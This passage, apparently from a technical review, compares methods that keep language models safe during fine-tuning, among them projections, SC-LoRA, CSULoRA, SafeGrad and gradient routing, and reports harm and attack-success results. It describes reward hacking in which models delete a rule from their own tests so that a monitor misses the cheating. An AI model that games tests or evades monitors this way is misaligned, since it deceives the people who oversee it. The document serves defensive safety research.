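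| Largest angle below 90° between T and F | Rounds until the error is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 30° | 4 |
| 60° | 17 |
| 80° | 151 |
| 89° | about 15,100 |

The method is therefore slowest for the best-separated subspaces, and its limit is also a poor target there. At 89 degrees, one round keeps 99.97% of a trusted update, while running to convergence deletes all of it. If T and F are estimates, the one-degree difference from perpendicular may be only estimation error.

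It is safer to stop after one round or to choose the directions with an SVD. The SVD of Q_TᵀQ_F gives one direction in T for each principal angle, and a developer can keep those whose cosine is below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, the forbidden component cannot exceed 10% of the length of the restricted update. For subspaces too large for this SVD, *Optimal Convergence Rates for Generalized Alternating Projections* (Fält and Giselsson, 2017) describes a faster iteration that moves part of the way to each subspace, or beyond it, and estimates the Friedrichs angle as it runs. This iteration still converges to the same shared directions, only faster.

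### Choosing directions by both criteria

Another option is to consider benefit and harm together when choosing T. Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, do this with subspace-constrained LoRA. They run the model on examples of the new task and on harmful questions paired with refusals, and compute the covariance of each layer's outputs on both. A subspace S gets the score

(1 − β) × (average squared length in S on the new task) − β × (average squared length in S on the refusals),

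where β is between 0 and 1. If the columns of Q form an orthonormal basis of S, the score is the sum of the diagonal entries of QᵀΔQ, where Δ = (1 − β)Cov₊ − βCov₋. The leading eigenvectors of Δ make this sum as large as possible.

For example, suppose three perpendicular output directions have these average squared lengths:

| Direction | New task | Refusals | Score, β = 0 | Score, β = 0.5 | Score, β = 0.9 |
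|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 | −7.1 |
| Second | 8 | 1 | 8 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

As β rises, the best single direction changes from the first to the second and then to the third. Refusals don't use the third direction at all, but it does little for the task.

The columns of the LoRA matrix B start as the chosen eigenvectors, and A is initialized so that BA reproduces the part of the layer's original output inside S. Luo and colleagues subtract this starting BA from the frozen weights, so the model initially behaves as before. Training can then move B's columns out of S, and they acknowledge that their method does not strongly constrain later updates. Freezing B would confine every change in the layer's output to S.

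In one test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics problems, with harmful answers replacing 1% of the data. CorDA, an earlier method for choosing LoRA's starting values, can use either kind of data but not both. All the runs below used the same learning rate:

| Data that set the starting directions | Answers with the worst harm grade | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LoRA) | 1.2% | 31.7% |
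| New task only (CorDA) | 67.3% | 43.8% |
| Refusals only (CorDA) | 1.2% | 40.3% |
| Both, β = 0.5 | 10.9% | 45.6% |
| Both, β = 0.9 | 1.2% | 45.3% |

With β = 0.9, the method gave the worst answers 1.2% of the time, the same rate as the original model, so it learned the most mathematics of any run that did no measurable damage. Ordinary LoRA reached 41.9% accuracy at a higher learning rate, but 41.5% of its answers had the worst grade. The comparison with CorDA suggests that both criteria help, though CorDA also calculates its directions differently and each result comes from a single run.

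The refusals came from 256 examples, and each example contributed one output vector per layer. At each layer, these vectors can span at most 256 of the 4,096 output dimensions, so the score treats every direction outside that span as harmless.

### Shrinking what nobody has classified

If researchers don't know whether the unclassified part is useful or harmful, they can keep a fraction of it. CSULoRA, the method of Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, splits a finished LoRA update X₀ into the four blocks described earlier, with the alignment delta defining the trusted directions on each side. It then looks for the update X that minimises

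½‖X − X₀‖_F² + ½ Σ λ_b ‖X_b‖_F²,

where X_b is the part of X in block b and the sum covers the three blocks that are not trusted on both sides. The left-hand term keeps X close to the original, and each λ_b sets a penalty on one block.

The blocks are perpendicular, so each can be solved separately. Setting the derivative for a block to zero gives X_b − X₀,b + λ_b X_b = 0, and therefore

X_b = X₀,b / (1 + λ_b).

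The block trusted on both sides has no penalty, so it is unchanged. The other blocks would also be unchanged if λ_b were 0, and as λ_b grows without limit, the formula approaches restriction.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues set λ_b to the block's energy divided by a reference energy, which is the trusted block's energy plus 5% of the total. Suppose the trusted block has an energy of 10, the two mixed blocks have 20 each and the last block has 50. The reference energy is then 15. The formula multiplies the mixed blocks by 0.43, which reduces their energies to 3.7 each, and the last block by 0.23, which reduces its energy to 2.7. The block that started with the most energy therefore ends with the least. No penalised block can keep more than a quarter of the reference energy, however much energy it had at first.

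The result can have a higher rank than the original LoRA update, so the last step truncates it to the original rank with an SVD. After this truncation, the trusted block is no longer exactly preserved.

To test the method, they fine-tuned two models on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. They counted an attack as successful if a pattern search found no refusal in the answer. They measured skill by the average score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

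| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: attacks that succeed | Llama-3.2-3B: skill | Gemma-3-4B: attacks that succeed | Gemma-3-4B: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.69% | 73.6% | 2.50% | 76.5% |
| LoRA | 60.58% | 83.0% | 48.85% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12% | 80.9% | 4.04% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.58% | 81.6% | 54.62% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.2% | 1.35% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA was the only method in this table that worked on both models. Its skill score was no lower than LoRA's on Gemma, but it was 3.8 points lower on Llama, a loss of 40% of what the model had gained from fine-tuning.

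Safe LoRA's similarity threshold may have left most of the Llama layers unprojected. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also tried a lower threshold, which selected very few layers. SaLoRA's weak results may be partly due to sample size, since the same team built its subspace from 64 safety examples, while SaLoRA's inventors used several hundred.

As with Safe LoRA, some of the benefit could come simply from shortening the update. In the numerical example, only 20% of the energy remains, so multiplying the whole LoRA update by 0.45 would be a good control.

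### Removing a component only when it conflicts

A projector deletes movement both ways along a direction, even if one way makes the model safer. *SafeGrad* (2025) avoids this by comparing the gradient g of the task loss with the gradient s of a safety loss. If gᵀs is negative, a step that lowers the task loss raises the safety loss, and the method removes the component of g along s:

g′ = g − (gᵀs / ‖s‖²)s.

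The task gradient g loses its component along s only when that component is negative. Otherwise g′ = g. For s = (1, 0), the task gradient (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4), but (3, 4) stays the same. An ordinary projector would turn both into (0, 4).

The allowed gradients, those with gᵀs ≥ 0, form a half-space. This half-space is not a subspace, because it contains (3, 4) but not (−3, −4). The agreement theorem therefore doesn't apply, and no choice of T makes restriction equal to this rule.

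In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a low-rank safety subspace. At each step, their method, safety-preserving fine-tuning, removes the parts of the task gradient that conflict with that subspace. They report that safety gradients occupy few directions while task gradients spread over many, that the two are often negatively correlated, and that one example is enough to estimate the main safety direction.

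This need not contradict Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that useful and harmful updates overlap, because their measure of overlap ignores sign. A half-space rule can separate updates that point in opposite directions along the same line, which a projector cannot do.

A method that uses several safety directions also needs a rule for which way along each one is safe, because singular vectors have no fixed sign. One could use the average safety gradient to choose the signs.

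Zhang and colleagues prove that their method converges on the task and that the drift in safety is bounded. A short calculation for a single safety gradient s gives a bound of this kind. A plain gradient step −ηg′ changes the safety loss by −ηsᵀg′ to first order, which is never positive. The remaining change is at most ½Lη²‖g′‖², where L is an upper bound on the curvature. After N steps with gradients no longer than G, the safety loss therefore rises by at most ½LNη²G². Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps halves this bound.

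If the estimate of s is off by a vector of length ε, the bound on the rise in safety loss increases by NηεG. Smaller steps don't reduce this extra term when the total amount of training, Nη, stays the same. Adam can also bring back a conflict that the method has removed, as it can with an ordinary projection.

In experiments, the method maintained performance on the new task and recovered nearly all of the original model's safety, even with adversarial training data. It also remained effective under longer fine-tuning and against jailbreaks that adapt to the model.

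The sign of s is most useful when the safety loss has a clear slope. If the model is already at a minimum, s is close to zero and its sign is mostly noise. *SafeGrad* uses a loss based on KL divergence. If that loss measures the distance from the original chat model's predictions, its gradient is exactly zero at the start, so the method can't detect a conflict until the model has begun to change. The rule also keeps everything perpendicular to s, so, like ordinary removal, it doesn't protect against harm in unclassified directions.

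### Rotating the weights before freezing some of them

Masks on individual weights make restriction and removal agree, but safety may depend on combinations of weights. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) therefore rotate each weight matrix before applying a mask. They replace W with WU, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors of the layer's input covariance on harmful prompts paired with refusals. They then freeze the 10% of entries in WU to which a safety loss is most sensitive and train the rest.

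The optimiser also works in the new coordinates, so this mask has the same advantages as one on the original weights.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on GSM8K, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak:

| Training | Attacks that succeed | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Mask in the original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
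| Mask after rotation | 6.9% | 39.0% |
| AsFT | 5.3% | 19.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the mask. Rotation lowered the attack success rate by a further 2.3 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Rotation seems to have made a larger difference in another version of Llama-2-7B, where 34% of attacks succeeded after 10% of the original weights were frozen, compared with 15% when the weights were rotated before freezing 10%.

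Freezing only 1% of the rotated entries worked about as well as freezing 10% (6.8% against 6.9%). Perhaps only the few most sensitive entries matter, but training in rotated coordinates could also be safer by itself, because Adam takes different steps there. A run with the rotation and nothing frozen would show which explanation is right.

AsFT's accuracy was close to the 20% that Ponkshe and colleagues measured for this model without fine-tuning. This fits the earlier calculation that AsFT's penalty is nearly a penalty on the length of the whole update. On Qwen-2.5-7B, however, AsFT had higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning.

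### Training the unwanted behaviour into a detachable part

Developers can decide in advance where a model will learn harmful behaviour, instead of searching for a harmful subspace. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to choose the location with masks that depend on the training example, so that different data update different parts of the network.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply the idea to reward hacking. They freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to every layer, a retain adapter for wanted behaviour and a forget adapter for unwanted behaviour. A monitor checks each answer during training:

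- If it flags reward hacking, only the forget adapter learns from the answer, with a doubled gradient.
- If it flags nothing, both adapters learn.
- On some extra tasks without known loopholes, the forget adapter is switched off and only the retain adapter learns.

After training, the developers delete the forget adapter. Let T be the parameters of the retain adapter and F those of the forget adapter. Every trainable parameter is in either T or F, and none is in both, so keeping only T produces the same model as deleting F. Coverage is 100% and every principal angle is 90 degrees, whatever the training data. Even though the two operations agree, the wrong behaviour can still end up in the retain adapter.

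In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target number and return the code that tests its answer. The monitor could detect a test that always passes, but not a test from which the model had deleted a rule. When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model stopped using tests that always pass and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. With routing, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers before the researchers deleted the forget adapter and in 1.6% afterwards, compared with 4.7% before training. Its success rate on a version of the task where cheating was impossible rose by about 16 percentage points.

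The most informative control updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one of them. The resulting model still cheated in about 22% of answers, so deleting an arbitrary half of the new parameters is not enough to stop the cheating.

Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on records of coding tasks, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating records. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it cheated in none of 99 new tasks. The cheating rate was about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data and 80% for the control without routing. Each figure comes from a single training run. Without the prompt, most methods had low cheating rates.

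Cheating that the monitor misses also trains the retain adapter, while useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. The method relies on the forget adapter learning cheating generally enough to include the kinds the monitor misses. This usually worked in six small test environments. In one of them, however, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "indeed" to sums, and when the researchers swapped the words that the monitor could and couldn't detect, the final model cheated about 60% of the time.

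The kind of adapter matters too. Two LoRA updates Δ₁ and Δ₂ to the same matrix have separate parameters, but the model uses only the sum W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If both could be any matrix, every unflagged example would give them the same gradient, so they would change the model in the same way even though their parameters are perpendicular. Ward and colleagues use separate neurons because they found that LoRA separated the behaviours less well. These neurons still write to the same residual stream, so perpendicular parameters don't guarantee independent effects.

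### What to check, and in what order

A practitioner with an estimated T and F can start with the cheapest measurements and train complete models only at the end.

1. **Coverage.** Take updates from a short training run and calculate their coverage for each matrix. If it is c, the two results differ by at least √(1 − c) of the update's length. At 30% coverage this is 84%, and better separation cannot reduce it. The developer then needs larger subspaces or a decision about the unclassified part, such as shrinking it.

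2. **Principal angles.** List all of them and divide T into directions that are nearly perpendicular to F and directions that overlap with it. The update's energy in the overlapping directions shows whether the overlap matters in practice. If it does, a sign-based rule may help, provided that movement one way is safe.

3. **Estimation error.** Re-estimate both subspaces from separate halves of the data and from new random seeds. If the errors e_T and e_F add up to more than the cosines from the previous step, the measured overlap could be entirely noise. More data or a rank with a clearer spectral gap should come before any complicated remedy.

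4. **Random-subspace control.** Repeat the intervention with random subspaces of the same dimension, and again with the original update shortened to the same length. If either is equally safe and learns as much, the chosen directions are not responsible for the benefit. For adapters, the equivalent control is to train both on everything and delete one.

5. **Behaviour under both operations.** Train one model with restriction and another with removal, and test both for harm and for the new skill. Geometry can't replace this step, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that directions with a strong effect on safety also affect useful learning. The pattern of results suggests what to do next:

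| Restriction | Removal | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe, learns | safe, learns | the difference hardly affects these tests | use either, and test more widely |
| safe, learns | unsafe | F misses some harmful directions | use restriction or enlarge F |
| safe, learns little | safe, learns | useful learning lies outside T | use removal or enlarge T |
| safe, learns little | unsafe | useful and harmful learning both lie outside T | try separate adapters or change the data |
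| unsafe | safe, learns | T contains harmful movement | use removal or choose T again |
| unsafe | unsafe | neither subspace captures the harm | estimate both again from new data |
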